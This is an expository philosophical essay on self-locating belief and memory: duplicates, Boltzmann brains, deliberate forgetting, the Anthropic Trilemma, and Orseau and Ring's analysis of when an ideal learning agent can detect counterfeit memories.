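Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that Dr Evil should remain confident that he is Dr Evil, even once he has a duplicate. Dr Evil knew who he was yesterday, and nobody has touched his memory since. The discussion above assumes instead that having a duplicate should put him in doubt.

In Schwarz's main example, someone decides to build a duplicate of her own brain and keep it in a vat. When she starts work on Monday, she is confident that she is not a brain in a vat. On Friday she switches the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as she has. Schwarz grants, for the sake of argument, that her evidence is now neutral about which brain is hers. The evidence makes it very probable that the world contains two such brains and that she has one of them. If two people in the same world are internally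 alike, her evidence can't rule out being one without ruling out being the other, and if it leaves both open, it supports them equally. Someone who updates from a fixed prior that treats the two places equally should therefore have credence 1/2 on Friday that she is in the vat.

Schwarz thinks she should stay confident that she isn't the duplicate. She knew on Monday what she would learn by Friday, and she never thought that having a duplicate would give her reason to doubt that she was an ordinary person. In his view, people shouldn't revise a belief because of news they fully expected. If she revises hers, she will no longer know where she was born or went to school, and she can foresee on Monday that this change will take her further from the truth.

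It could also cost her money. Suppose she copies her whole body and its surroundings, and on Monday she pays $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if she once went to school. On Saturday, she thinks the ticket is worth only about $0.50, so she sells it back for $0.60 and loses $0.30. This bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that the woman doesn't, whereas the one who cheated the Shangri-La traveller had to remember which way she went. He can make the duplicate the same offer on Saturday, but the duplicate never went to school and never paid for a ticket, so it gains $0.60, and the two together finish $0.30 ahead. Schwarz acknowledges the bookmaker may not be able to guarantee himself a profit, but thinks it is enough that the woman, who cares only about her own money, can foresee her loss and avoid it.

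Schwarz's last argument is about self-deception. A woman finds a lump in her neck and is terrified it might be cancer. She has 100 copies of herself made, all with harmless cysts. If she then gives equal credence to being the original and to being each of the copies, she should be at least 99% confident that her own lump is harmless. Nobody should be able to become confident about their health this way. This seems to be Schwarz's strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on how one counts the copies' winnings.

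Schwarz argues that a prior favouring ordinary people over brains in vats would not avoid these problems. Suppose a scanner copies an entire kitchen with its owner sitting at the table. The prior doesn't help here, because neither the owner nor the copy is a brain in a vat. In another variation, aliens make a perfect copy of the Earth and announce that in ten years they will turn everyone on the original into brains in vats. Under Schwarz's principle, people on Earth should stay confident that they are on the original. Ten years later, they should become confident that they are brains in vats.

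Schwarz's view has an awkward consequence in Coma. If Al stays certain that he is Al, he should become certain of heads when he wakes, since he knew that he would wake only after heads. In 100 experiments, about ten of the people who wake would be Al, and the other 90 or so would be duplicates who were equally certain but wrong. Schwarz could reply that the duplicates aren't continuing anyone's earlier reasoning. He regards rules of updating as rules for how a state of belief should develop, not as advice to someone who wakes up wondering what to think. To make this more plausible in the vat case, he suggests that the builder might start with copies of a stranger's brain and change them at random until one happens to match hers. The brain in the vat would then match hers by coincidence and wouldn't be a later stage of her. In Coma, though, the researchers copy Al directly, so it is harder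 to deny that the duplicate inherits his beliefs.

### Three chests

Weatherson's view that past knowledge can remain part of one's evidence gives the woman another way to stay confident. She really remembers going to school, whereas the duplicate only seems to. If genuine memories are evidence and false ones aren't, her evidence favours being the original, so she can keep her Monday beliefs without going against it.

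Schwarz tests this idea with a case in which an experimenter replaces a subject's memories. A treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. The experimenter opens the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday while the subject watches. If she sees the treasure, the experimenter puts her that night into the state she would have been in if the chest had been empty. So on Wednesday she seems to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is.

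If the treasure is in the blue chest, both memories are genuine, and her credence in blue should rise from 1/3 to nearly 1. If it is in the red chest, only her memory of the empty green chest is genuine. Her evidence rules out green but leaves red and blue open, so her credence in blue should rise to 1/2. It should also rise to 1/2 if the treasure is in the green chest. Her confidence in blue therefore rises wherever the treasure is, and she can know this in advance. She could reassure herself about the lump by asking the experimenter to put the treasure in the blue chest only if the lump is harmless.

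Schwarz himself thinks the subject should give each chest a probability of 1/3 throughout, as if she were learning nothing. This is more cautious than his defence of the mountain traveller who stays certain of her route, and close to Arntzenius's view of that traveller. The tampering partly explains the difference. If the experimenter only planted images of an empty chest, Schwarz thinks the subject should ignore them and keep her earlier belief. But here her state on Wednesday can't depend on what she saw, so any rule that relied on what she saw would sometimes mislead her.

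### When one person becomes two

The duplicates so far are newly created people, but a person could also divide into several people with an equal claim to her past. Suppose a machine can do this, and a woman and her friend Pedro agree to an experiment with 100 identical-looking rooms. While they sleep, the experimenter tosses a coin with a 99% chance of heads. If it lands heads, he puts the woman in one room at random and splits Pedro into 99 people, who fill the other rooms. If it lands tails, he puts Pedro in one room and splits the woman into 99 people instead. How confident should someone who wakes with the woman's memories and knows the arrangement be that the coin landed heads?

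Schwarz thinks her credence should still be 99%, because she expected to wake in one of the rooms and has learned nothing about the coin. Yet her evidence seems to favour 1/2. All the rooms are occupied whichever way the coin landed, and she can tell that she isn't a Pedro. Only one occupant in 100 isn't a Pedro after heads, compared with 99 in 100 after tails, so

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{not a Pedro}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} = \frac{1}{2}$$

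In 100 such experiments, the coin would land heads about 99 times, but only about half of the people who woke with the woman's memories would be in rooms where it had landed heads. As with Beauty, the answer depends on whether we count experiments or wakings. Forgetting doesn't explain the change from 99% to 50%, since everyone with the woman's memories still has all the evidence she had before she fell asleep.

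Schwarz argues that a rule for updating beliefs applies whether or not the woman survives being split, because each person who wakes has a state of belief that developed from hers. Someone might object that she can't survive it, so waking up at all should make her certain of heads. Schwarz replies that the same reasoning would let anyone refute a serious interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which people divide all the time, just by noticing that they are still alive.

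The alternative rule is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of successors it would produce, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, derive this rule from Indifference and an assumption about irrelevant information. They first imagine many copies of a person going through the same experiment independently, so that the proportions are almost certain. They then assume that telling each copy which one she is shouldn't change what she expects to happen next.

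In their example, Freya and Wigner go to sleep in a laboratory where someone tosses a fair coin and duplicates Freya, but not Wigner, if it lands heads. When they wake, they can't tell whether there is a second Freya. The rule gives Freya a credence of 1/3 in tails and Wigner 1/2, although they have the same information about the coin. Since they will both see the same coin, no single probability distribution can give both predictions. Under Schwarz's rule, they would both stay at 1/2.

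### Credence as a measure of concern

Perhaps there is no correct credence for Dr Evil. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) distinguishes Dr Evil's uncertainty from that of someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is. Like Meacham's man who last saw a clock at 6:00, the sleeper is unsure which possible world she is in, and biological processes determined when she woke. Adlam calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating. Dr Evil's is purely self-locating, because both people he might be exist in the same world. No process placed him in one body or the other, so his credence cannot be matched to the probabilities of such a process. Adlam concludes that any credence is rationally permissible if it obeys the laws of probability.

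She considers whether betting could single out one credence as correct. In an example she adapts from the philosopher David Albert, researchers make five copies of a person, destroy the original and keep the copies in comas for a year. The researchers randomly assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each copy in proportion to its number. Before the copies can notice how heavy they are, each bets on which number it has. They reason alike, so they all make the same bet. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on 1, which is right for two of the five. But if they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, and mass is proportional to food, they should bet on 10, because that copy has 10/18 of the total mass.

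In an ordinary bet, someone who has decided what she wants still has to find out how often the coin lands heads. Adlam points out that the copies have nothing further to find out once they have decided how much each of them matters. She suggests that purely self-locating credences simply express how much a person cares about each of the people she might be. This also explains why the vat builder's bets are hard to assess. They lose $0.30 for the woman and make $0.30 for the pair, so whether the result is bad depends on whether one counts the woman's money alone or the pair's combined.

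Dr Evil might protest that he already knows whom he cares about, namely himself, and wants to know whether he is about to be tortured. Adlam would answer that Dr Evil can't choose a policy that favours himself over the duplicate, because they will reason alike. That is true, but his question still has meaning, because he could be told the answer a minute later and it would matter a great deal to him. Adlam's view also allows him to be almost certain that he is the original even if the defenders have made a million duplicates, all of whom would be almost certain of the same thing.

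Adlam also has her own objection to Coma. Only one person is awake, so the remaining possibilities are "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate", which belong to different worlds. The uncertainty is now superficial, and she accepts that there is a uniquely rational credence in heads. But she denies that Elga can apply that value to Toss and Duplication, where credences about who one is are unconstrained. Her view implies that people need not always conditionalize when they learn something. If a man is 90% confident that he is Al and then learns what he would know in Coma, conditionalizing would move his credence in heads to 1/2, which would be a mistake if the right credence in Coma is 10%.

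### One agent in several bodies

Markus Müller holds that when Dr Evil reads the message, there is no fact about which of the two men he is. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) identifies an agent at a given moment with its self state, the pattern of information that makes it up. Two brains with the same pattern are two realizations of one agent, just as two copies of a book contain the same novel. On this view, Dr Evil is the pattern that both brains share, rather than one man who doesn't know which of the two he is.

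The agent can still ask what it will experience next. Müller proposes that each possible next experience has an objective probability, which depends only on the agent's present self state. It is the probability that an ideal method of predicting patterns would give if it had a complete description of that state. So a Dr Evil who refuses to surrender should ask how likely torture is to follow from his present state, and the number of bodies in that state doesn't settle the answer. This clearly replaces the question about identity, but it gives him little practical help, because the theory's quantities are typically incomputable and he doesn't know the full description of his own state.

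Müller thinks a new theory is necessary because existing physics doesn't determine what people who are about to be copied should expect. His slides for a talk, also titled *Algorithmic idealism*, describe a case where a laboratory duplicates Freya, with the two copies on opposite sides of a room. Wigner asks which side she is on, and the experiment destroys whichever copy is slower to reply, so he hears only from the survivor. If Wigner doesn't know about the duplication, he will assume that Freya was on only one side, and that he can assign a probability to which side it was.

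Suppose the copy on the right answers first in 70% of trials. Wigner can then predict with 70% confidence that the surviving Freya will remember the right side of the room. But before the experiment, Freya might want to know which side *she* will see, and she can't infer this from the 70% figure, because she might see the left side and then be destroyed. On Müller's theory, the probability of what she sees first depends only on her state beforehand, so the later destruction of one copy doesn't change it.

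Jones and Müller also describe a version with memory erasure. One copy of Freya wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. The experimenters then put them to sleep, erase their memories of the rooms and merge them into a single Freya. Outside observers could repeat this as often as they liked, but they would always find one Freya in each room, so they could never measure how often "she" saw green. Any probability she gives to green is therefore consistent with classical physics. A principle of indifference would make it 1/2, but classical physics doesn't include that principle. She can't check her prediction afterwards either, because she has lost the memory that would have confirmed it.

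Müller's first model of his theory has trouble with this kind of case. It represents each self state as a string of binary digits and adds one digit at every step, so each state contains a record of all the earlier ones and an agent can never forget anything. Müller calls this unrealistic and is working on a better version.

### Memories with no past

Cosmologists have to consider duplicates that nobody made. In a large enough universe, random movements of matter would occasionally assemble a working brain. Such a hypothetical brain, called a Boltzmann brain, might seem to remember 30 years on Earth although it had existed for only a moment. In some models of the universe, Boltzmann brains far outnumber ordinary ones. Müller uses a ratio of $10^{100}$ to one as an illustration. If many of them are in exactly the same state as a cosmologist who is studying such a model, Indifference implies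 that she is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

She can't rule out being a Boltzmann brain just because she goes on seeing an ordinary room. Most Boltzmann brains would disintegrate or see something very strange within moments, but her only evidence that she has lasted longer is her memory of the last few moments, and a brain that had just formed could have the same memories.

More seriously, the theory undermines the evidence for it. The cosmologist believes her model because she remembers reading about telescopes and experiments. If she is a Boltzmann brain, those memories arose by chance and have no connection with any telescope. So if she accepts the model and concludes that she is probably a Boltzmann brain, she loses her reason for accepting it. If she then gives up the model, she has no reason to distrust her memories, and they support the model again. The physicist Sean Carroll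 calls this cognitive instability.

The cosmologist's reason for doubting her memories comes from those same memories. The traveller in Shangri-La doesn't have this problem, because the guardians leave her memory of their plan alone. She can keep believing in the plan while doubting which route she took.

This gives her a reason not to accept a model of this kind, but it doesn't show that the model is false. A universe could consist mostly of Boltzmann brains even if nobody in it could have good evidence for that.

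The argument also needs Indifference, or something like it, to get from the number of Boltzmann brains to the cosmologist's credence that she is one. Adlam rejects that step, and adds that people might reasonably ignore Boltzmann brains when they bet, because a brain that lasts a moment can't enjoy its winnings. But if any credence is permissible, the cosmologist is also free to believe that she *is* a Boltzmann brain, so Adlam's view allows her to trust her memories without giving her a reason to. Müller's theory does give her a reason, because it predicts that the regularities in her present state will probably continue. She should therefore expect her ordinary life to go on however many Boltzmann brains there are.

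Schwarz's defence of the vat builder is harder to apply here. He thinks any sensible prior must favour situations in which the evidence isn't misleading, but even a million-to-one preference for ordinary brains would be far too small to offset odds of $10^{100}$ to one against them. The cosmologist also can't appeal to a Monday on which she had no duplicates, since the Boltzmann brains may have existed long before she was born. Under Schwarz's principle, she should keep whatever credence she already had that she was an ordinary person, supposing that the universe was full of such brains, but the principle doesn't determine what that credence should have been.

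## Forgetting on purpose to change one's prospects

A hundred prisoners, exact copies with the same memories, sit in identical cells. The guards have chosen one at random to shoot tomorrow. Tonight a guard tells him this and offers him a device that will erase the warning from his memory. He gladly uses it, reasoning that without the warning he could be any of the hundred and would have a 99% chance of surviving, but the guards still shoot him in the morning.

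The prisoner was right about what he would believe. His credence that he would be shot was 1 after the warning. Once he erased his memory of the warning, it should have been 1/100, if he should give equal credence to being each of the copies. But the guards already had his cell number, and one prisoner would be shot regardless of what anyone remembered.

The device also affects the other 99. Suppose everyone knows that the guard always warns the chosen man. Without the device, a prisoner who has had no visit can be sure that he is safe. With it, he may have had a visit and erased it. If the chosen man erases the warning with probability $e$, a prisoner who remembers no warning should have a credence in being shot of

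$$\frac{e}{99 + e}$$

This is 1/100 if the chosen man always erases. Without the device, one man is certain that he will die and 99 are certain that they won't, whereas with it each of the hundred has credence 1/100 that he will die. The credences add up to 1 either way, and erasing the warning spreads the fear among the men without changing the danger.

Forgetting can change an outcome if it changes what somebody does. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, point out that confidence helps people with imperfect willpower to make an effort, so a student who forgets a bad mark may do better in the next exam. Forgetting can also change what other people do. An inventor might refuse to show her idea to a buyer who could steal it, but agree if he was certain to forget it unless he paid. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explores bargains of this kind with an imaginary drug,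 Pill X, and argues that artificial agents could really forget on such terms. The prisoner's forgetting doesn't change what the guards do, and if he could have appealed against his sentence, forgetting would have made things worse.

### Rejoining other branches

A stronger version of the claim relies on many copies of the agent in different worlds. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Suppose two branches differ by one photon in a man's room. In one, the photon hits his eye and he sees a faint red flash, which he soon forgets and which leaves no trace in his mind. In the other, he sees nothing. If an agent is just a mental state, as Müller holds about Dr Evil and his duplicate, the man exists in both branches before the flash, divides when he sees it and becomes one again when he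 forgets it.

Someone who accepts this can say that the prison is a bad comparison. The prisoner loses track of a fact about which man the guards have chosen. But if the person who forgets *is* his mental state, there is no such fact about which of the two branches he is in, and forgetting changes which branches contain him.

*Magic by forgetting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to a rare disease. A patient meditates until her mind is blank and she has forgotten that she is ill. Many of her copies in other branches are in the same blank state, and the healthy ones outnumber the ill ones a thousand to one. The post argues that her next experience is equally likely to be that of any of these copies, so her chance of still having the disease is only about one in a thousand.

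This requires a multiverse of some kind and healthy copies who reach exactly the same state as the patient. Commenters on the post doubt that they would. By the time she tries to forget the disease, it has affected much else in her mind, and she would have to undo all of that. She must even forget that she was trying to forget. The more she empties her mind, the easier it is to find a match, but the less of her remains. One commenter imagines a mind on a damaged robot that deletes itself and starts a blank one. The new mind is in the same state as blank minds on undamaged robots, but the old one has died. Müller's *Law without law* (2017) similarly speculates that if a meteorite strike erased most of a man's memory, his sequence of experiences might start again from the beginning.

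Physically rejoining the branches would be harder still. As *Quantum erasing the memory of Wigner's friend* (2020) explains, undoing a measurement means reversing its effects on everything that has recorded the result, which is practically impossible for a memory with many parts. But a defender doesn't need the branches to rejoin, because the patient's medical notes can differ between branches as long as her mental state is the same.

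Most critics deny that her next experience is a random draw from all the matching copies. One parodies the method as taking someone who isn't a random sample, assuming that she is, and calling the absurd result magic. On the alternative view, a future person is *her* because of an unbroken path from her present body and mind, and that path leads to a sick person. The post replies that paths give strange results too. If someone splits in two and one half splits again, following the paths gives the three resulting people probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although they are exactly alike. A commenter finds nothing strange in this. If a person's ball gets mixed up with an identical one, and someone puts one of the two at random into a bag with a third, the chances that each ball is hers are also 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Another commenter objects that one of the balls really is the original, whereas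 all three people continue the person who split.

Even if the draw is random, it doesn't reduce the amount of illness. Suppose there are three copies, one ill, and all three meditate. The ill one has a 2/3 chance of waking up healthy, but each healthy one has a 1/3 chance of waking up ill, so the expected number of cures equals the expected number of new cases. The post's author accepts this and appeals to self-interest instead, since the patient knows that she is the ill one. Her healthy copies would then have every reason not to take part. The method works only if they forget their health for some other reason, as people perhaps do in sleep, and she takes advantage of them.

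The self-interested version also requires the patient to be one particular copy before she forgets and a random one afterwards. If the condemned prisoner is all hundred men at once, a hundredth of him dies whether or not he uses the device. If he is only one of them, forgetting which one doesn't give him a new chance of being another. He gains only if he starts as one man and erasure turns him into all of them, and the critics deny that it does this.

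Mitra (2009), in *Changing the past by forgetting*, gives the argument a mathematical form. A machine observer saves its memory every day and resets itself to the saved state if it learns of a coming disaster, which happens with probability $p$. It also resets itself at random on a fraction $q$ of the occasions when it has learned of no disaster. The probability that it resets, and the probability that it then learns of a disaster, are

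$$P_{\text{reset}} = p + (1-p)q \qquad P_{\text{dis}} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}$$

If $p$ is 0.001 and $q$ is 0.1, an observer that has just reset has only about a 1% chance of facing the disaster. Mitra concludes that an observer that has learned of a disaster can be almost sure to escape it by resetting. He assumes that the many-worlds interpretation is true, that an observer's conscious state is a fairly coarse description of its physical state, and that the usual quantum probabilities apply. One could object that the branches heading for disaster already differ from the others when the machine saves its memory. Mitra agrees that they probably do, but sees no reason why the observer's conscious state should differ too.

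The two probabilities multiply to $p$, so resetting doesn't make disasters any rarer. Mitra points this out, and adds that the same formulas hold without many worlds and that the observer could never verify its escape. The random resets are essential, because if the machine reset only after bad news, $q$ would be 0 and it would be certain to hear the same news again. An observer that resets at random plays the same role as the healthy copies. With $q$ at 0.1, it goes from having no sign of a disaster to a 1% chance of one.

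### The Anthropic Trilemma

Copying seems to offer more than an exchange of places. In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a person who exists as a computer program and buys a ticket in a quantum lottery, with one chance in a billion of winning. He suspends himself before the draw. If the ticket loses, the computer restarts him. If it wins, the computer runs a trillion copies of him for ten seconds, long enough to see that they have won, and then merges them back into one program. The copies are identical, so merging them loses nothing.

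If every copy counts equally, winning experiences outweigh losing ones by $10^{12} \times 10^{-9}$, or 1,000 to 1, so he should be about 99.9% sure that he will see himself win. The merged program will remember winning, and he won't notice the merger. He seems to have won the lottery with ten seconds of extra computing.

One can accept this, but then anyone with enough computers could steer his own future in a way that nobody else could detect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the person should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. The difficulty is that someone who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen, so the laws of probability require

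$$P(\text{won at 15 s}) \approx 1 \times 0.999 + 0 \times 0.001 = 0.999$$

Bostrom's answer is one in a billion, so it gives up the ordinary rule for combining probabilities.

Another response is to deny that there is any fact about which future person one will be. Yudkowsky objects that a selfish man could then jump off a cliff without fear, since someone else would hit the ground. He adds that the man would have no more reason to expect to wake up as himself than as Britney Spears. One can reply that selfishness just means caring about whoever will have one's memories and character. That gives the man a reason not to jump, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about what the man will see next.

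One might deny that a trillion identical copies have more experience than one. But a large enough universe contains at least one copy of every experience, including those of Boltzmann brains, so even if ordinary brains outnumbered Boltzmann brains, that would no longer make one more likely to be an ordinary brain. Forgetting also creates a loophole in this view. Each copy could see a small detail that the others don't, which makes them a trillion different people, and then forget it so that they can merge.

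Quantum branching itself avoids the problem. When a quantum state splits into a trillion branches, their weights add up to the weight of the original, and if the branches merge, the total is still the same. Splitting and merging therefore can't make winning more likely. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable but doesn't see how to apply it to computers, where the number of processors running a mind really can go up. (Vanessa Kosoy's answer, which comes later, starts from a theory of machine agents.)

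Suppose the chance of winning the draw is 1/2, and the computer makes four copies of a winner and one of a loser. Before the draw, the person can expect to win with probability 1/2. A copy who wakes without seeing the result can reason that four of the five possible copies are winners, and so have credence 4/5 in having won. These needn't conflict, because the first is about what will happen to the person and the second is about which copy one is. But credence in having won then rises from 1/2 to 4/5 without any news about the draw, and anyone who rejected that kind of change in Sleeping Beauty's case will reject it here.

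*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* replaces Yudkowsky's question about expectation with a series of trades in a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Before the draw, the player wouldn't give up one chocolate bar to get two if she wins. After the copying, but before anyone has seen the result, each copy is almost certain that she has won and would make the same trade. The player can foresee this and would pay to stop her copies from trading, so a dealer can profit from her change of mind. The post concludes that the intuitions behind her choices must be wrong.

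A commenter compares her to someone with ordinary amnesia. In the commenter's example, a woman learns that she is about to have a breakdown, during which she will forget this conversation and be convinced that she will die within the hour. During the breakdown, someone will offer her five chocolate bars later for one now, and she will refuse. So she gives an agent two bars now to make the trade for her, and ends up three bars ahead instead of the four she would have gained with a sound mind. Her loss is limited and comes from losing knowledge, which doesn't make her preferences inconsistent. The comparison is fair as far as gains and losses are concerned, but the woman's breakdown gives her a false belief, whereas the copies seem to reason correctly from what they know.

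In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai proposes to stop using expected experience in decisions and to choose the best policy from the outset, as in his answer to the absent-minded driver problem. But people's preferences are largely about what they expect to experience. Suppose someone who will be tortured in an hour can make copies of herself, none of whom will be tortured. She can't use Dai's approach to decide whether to make as many as possible, so that she can expect to be one of them, until she restates her fear as a preference about what happens in the world. Dai knows no obvious way to do that, and twelve years later he wrote that he was not aware of any significant progress.

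### What a missing memory shows

Forgetting on purpose may become possible without copies or branches. *Eternal Sunshine of the Rational Mind*, an online discussion, began with a news report about an experiment in which neuroscientist André Fenton's laboratory trained animals to avoid a mild electric shock in one part of a chamber. The animals still remembered this a month later, but after an injection into the brain of ZIP, a drug that interferes with a molecule called PKMzeta, they had to learn it again from the beginning. One participant said that he would erase nothing if people could do the same, and another replied that he must already have erased something.

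The joke has a serious point, since a person who remembers nothing terrible can no longer take that as proof that nothing terrible happened. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability of an event that she would certainly remember unless she erased it, and $e$ the probability that she would erase it. If she remembers no such event, her credence that it happened should be

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{no memory}) = \frac{\pi e}{\pi e + (1 - \pi)}$$

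With $\pi = 0.05$ and $e = 0.8$, this is $0.04/0.99$, or about 0.04. If erasure were impossible, it would be 0, and if she always erased such events, it would be 0.05. So the absence of a memory is still evidence against the event, but very weak evidence. If there are twenty independent kinds of event like this and she remembers none of them, the probability that she has erased at least one is about 56%.

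This assumes that erasure leaves no gap in memory. Suppose instead that it always leaves one, and that people who have erased nothing have one only 1% of the time. If she finds a gap, her credence that the event happened should rise to $0.04/(0.04 + 0.0095)$, or about 81%, so she can infer most of what she wanted to forget from a clumsy erasure.

A person can detect her own selective forgetting even if it leaves no gap in her memory. Someone who remembers every good review of her work and forgets every bad one can infer that a review was bad if she has no memory of it. She can stay in doubt only if she sometimes forgets good reviews too. Bénabou and Tirole model this kind of self-deception as a game between a person's earlier and later selves. The game usually has several equilibria, and in some of them positive thinking is self-defeating.

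People seem to forget selectively. In the experiments behind *The dynamics of motivated beliefs* (2020), participants who got negative feedback on an IQ test tended to suppress their memory of the feedback, and even of the test itself. They did this much less if they knew they would later earn money for accurate recall. This suggests that some of the forgetting depends on what people stand to gain from it, although they may not be aware of choosing to forget.

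### Resolving never to erase

One participant in the discussion of the animal experiments resolves never to erase any memories, so that he will never have to wonder what he has erased. He compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put £1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave £1,000 in an open one. He thinks that being the kind of person who never erases memories brings peace of mind, just as being the kind of person who takes only the closed box makes the player rich.

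The formula supports him up to a point. If his resolution reduces $e$ from 0.8 to 0.05, his credence in the forgotten event falls from 0.04 to about 0.003. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem can reliably tell what kind of person the player is, while he has to judge himself from memory. If he had broken his resolution, he could have erased that memory too, and he would feel just as resolute now. He admits that his defence is limited and that he can think of nothing better except a binding legal contract. A clinic that kept a register and refused to treat anyone who had signed such a contract would reassure him far more than a private promise, because he could check the register.

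The resolution also can't lower his average credence in the event. As in the prison, it affects only how the worry is distributed. Before he knows whether the event will happen, his expected later credence is 0.05, with or without erasure. If he never erases, he will probably be free of doubt, but he has a 5% chance of having to live with the memory. If he might erase, he will probably have a slight doubt for the rest of his life.

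Remembering can do more harm than worrying, though. Another participant asks him to imagine months or years of torture, and suggests that someone with such memories might erase them and keep a written record. Others answer that even terrible memories are valuable experience, or that separating the memory from the distress is what helps a traumatized person. The written record nearly does that, provided she can bear to read it. She would still be certain that the torture had happened but would no longer relive it, so she would gain from the erasure without having to believe anything false about her past or future.

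## Counterfeit memories in ideal learning agents

Someone who has erased a memory can rely on a written record of it only if nobody tampers with the record. A machine's entire memory is vulnerable in the same way, since it is stored in a physical device that other things can alter. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring ask whether a machine with unlimited computing power could always tell that its memory was false, and what it should believe if it couldn't.

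### AIXI and its perfect memory

The starting point is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment while trying to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

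AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. A program that is $\ell$ binary digits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler hypotheses count for more. Suppose there were only three programs to consider, with lengths of 2, 3 and 3. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which correspond to probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If an observation contradicted the shortest program, AIXI would discard it, and the other two would then have a probability of 1/2 each. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice at step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps in one line:

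$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $U$ is a computer that can run any program $q$. The sum on the right adds the weights of all the programs that fit both AIXI's experience so far and one particular future. The rest of the line averages over the possible futures, assuming AIXI will also choose the best action at every later step. No real machine could do this calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish.

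AIXI is a prior-based updater whose evidence is its entire history. According to Hutter, it remembers that history perfectly, so its evidence only grows and it also obeys ordinary conditionalization. It always knows what time it is because it can count the entries in its history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because its mind is outside the world it acts on. They mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running his mind.

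In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment returns the agent's entire memory at each step, instead of just one new observation. This memory is a list of past actions and observations, which the environment may have altered. The agent chooses its next action based on the list. Orseau and Ring first assume that the agent doesn't suspect tampering, just as people generally don't suspect that anyone has altered their memories.

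### Checking a memory against one's own habits

Orseau and Ring call a remembered history true if it has one entry for each step the agent has taken and no entry changes when later ones arrive. Any other history is counterfeit. A history is consistent with the agent's policy if every action in it is the one the policy would have chosen, given the entries before it.

Their first theorem is that some histories are provably counterfeit. An agent with a fixed, deterministic policy can work out what it would have done at each point in its memory. If the memory contains a different action, something has altered it.

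For example, suppose an agent chooses 0 on its first step and afterwards always repeats its last observation. It observes 1, 1, 0 and 1. The table gives its genuine memory and three altered ones.

| Memory | Actions | Observations | Consistent with the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Yes |
| Third observation changed | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, **1**, 1 | No, the fourth action should be 1 |
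| Last observation changed | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, **0** | Yes |
| Last two entries deleted and second observation changed | 0, 1 | 1, **0** | Yes |

The agent can detect the first alteration because it once acted on the observation that has changed. It can't detect the other two, because no action in the altered memory depends on the changed observation. An agent that always chose 0 could never detect a changed observation.

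The proof assumes that each new memory entry records what the agent really did, which the two conditions for a true history don't require. Without this assumption, an environment could record the wrong action when the agent acts and never change the entry. The memory would then be true by the definition, although the agent could prove that it had never taken that action. Orseau and Ring evidently intend this assumption, and the theorem is correct once it is added.

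The second theorem shows that some tampering can go undetected for ever, however complicated the agent's behaviour is. The environment repeatedly lets the memory grow without interference for a while, then deletes the most recent part and changes the last observation that remains. In the example, it could let the agent add four entries, wait for its next action and then return only the first two of these, with the second observation changed, as in the last row of the table. Each round takes five steps and leaves two more entries in memory. After 100 steps, the agent has 40 entries and the environment has rewritten its memory 20 times. The agent finds nothing wrong, because every action in its memory is one that it took in response to the entries before it.

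The environment can do this without understanding the agent, by getting a choice from it, erasing its memory of that choice and giving it a different observation. The agent in the example chose 1 after the observations 1 and 1, and it will choose 0 after the observations 1 and 0. Anyone controlling the environment would learn both choices, although the agent would remember making only one. Orseau and Ring remark that the environment may get more information out of the agent than the agent can detect.

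### An agent with a trustworthy clock

This trick leaves the memory too short, so an agent with a tamper-proof clock would notice. Orseau and Ring call a history watch-consistent if its number of entries matches the time. To deceive such an agent, the environment has to replace old entries without changing how many there are.

Counterfeiting memories is much harder, because the environment can no longer query the agent twice. Suppose the agent reads a memory with nine entries at step 10 and responds to it. Suppose the environment then presents ten entries at step 11, with a change somewhere among the first nine. The tenth entry must contain the action that the agent would have chosen after reading the altered nine, which it never saw, so the environment has to predict that action. The environments in this part of the paper are computable, meaning that a computer program could produce everything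 they do, but the ideal agents are not. Tampering can therefore succeed only when the agent's behaviour is simple enough for a program to predict.

Orseau and Ring consider agents with three different aims. They call their conclusions "statements" rather than theorems and support them with arguments, because full proofs would need more formal machinery.

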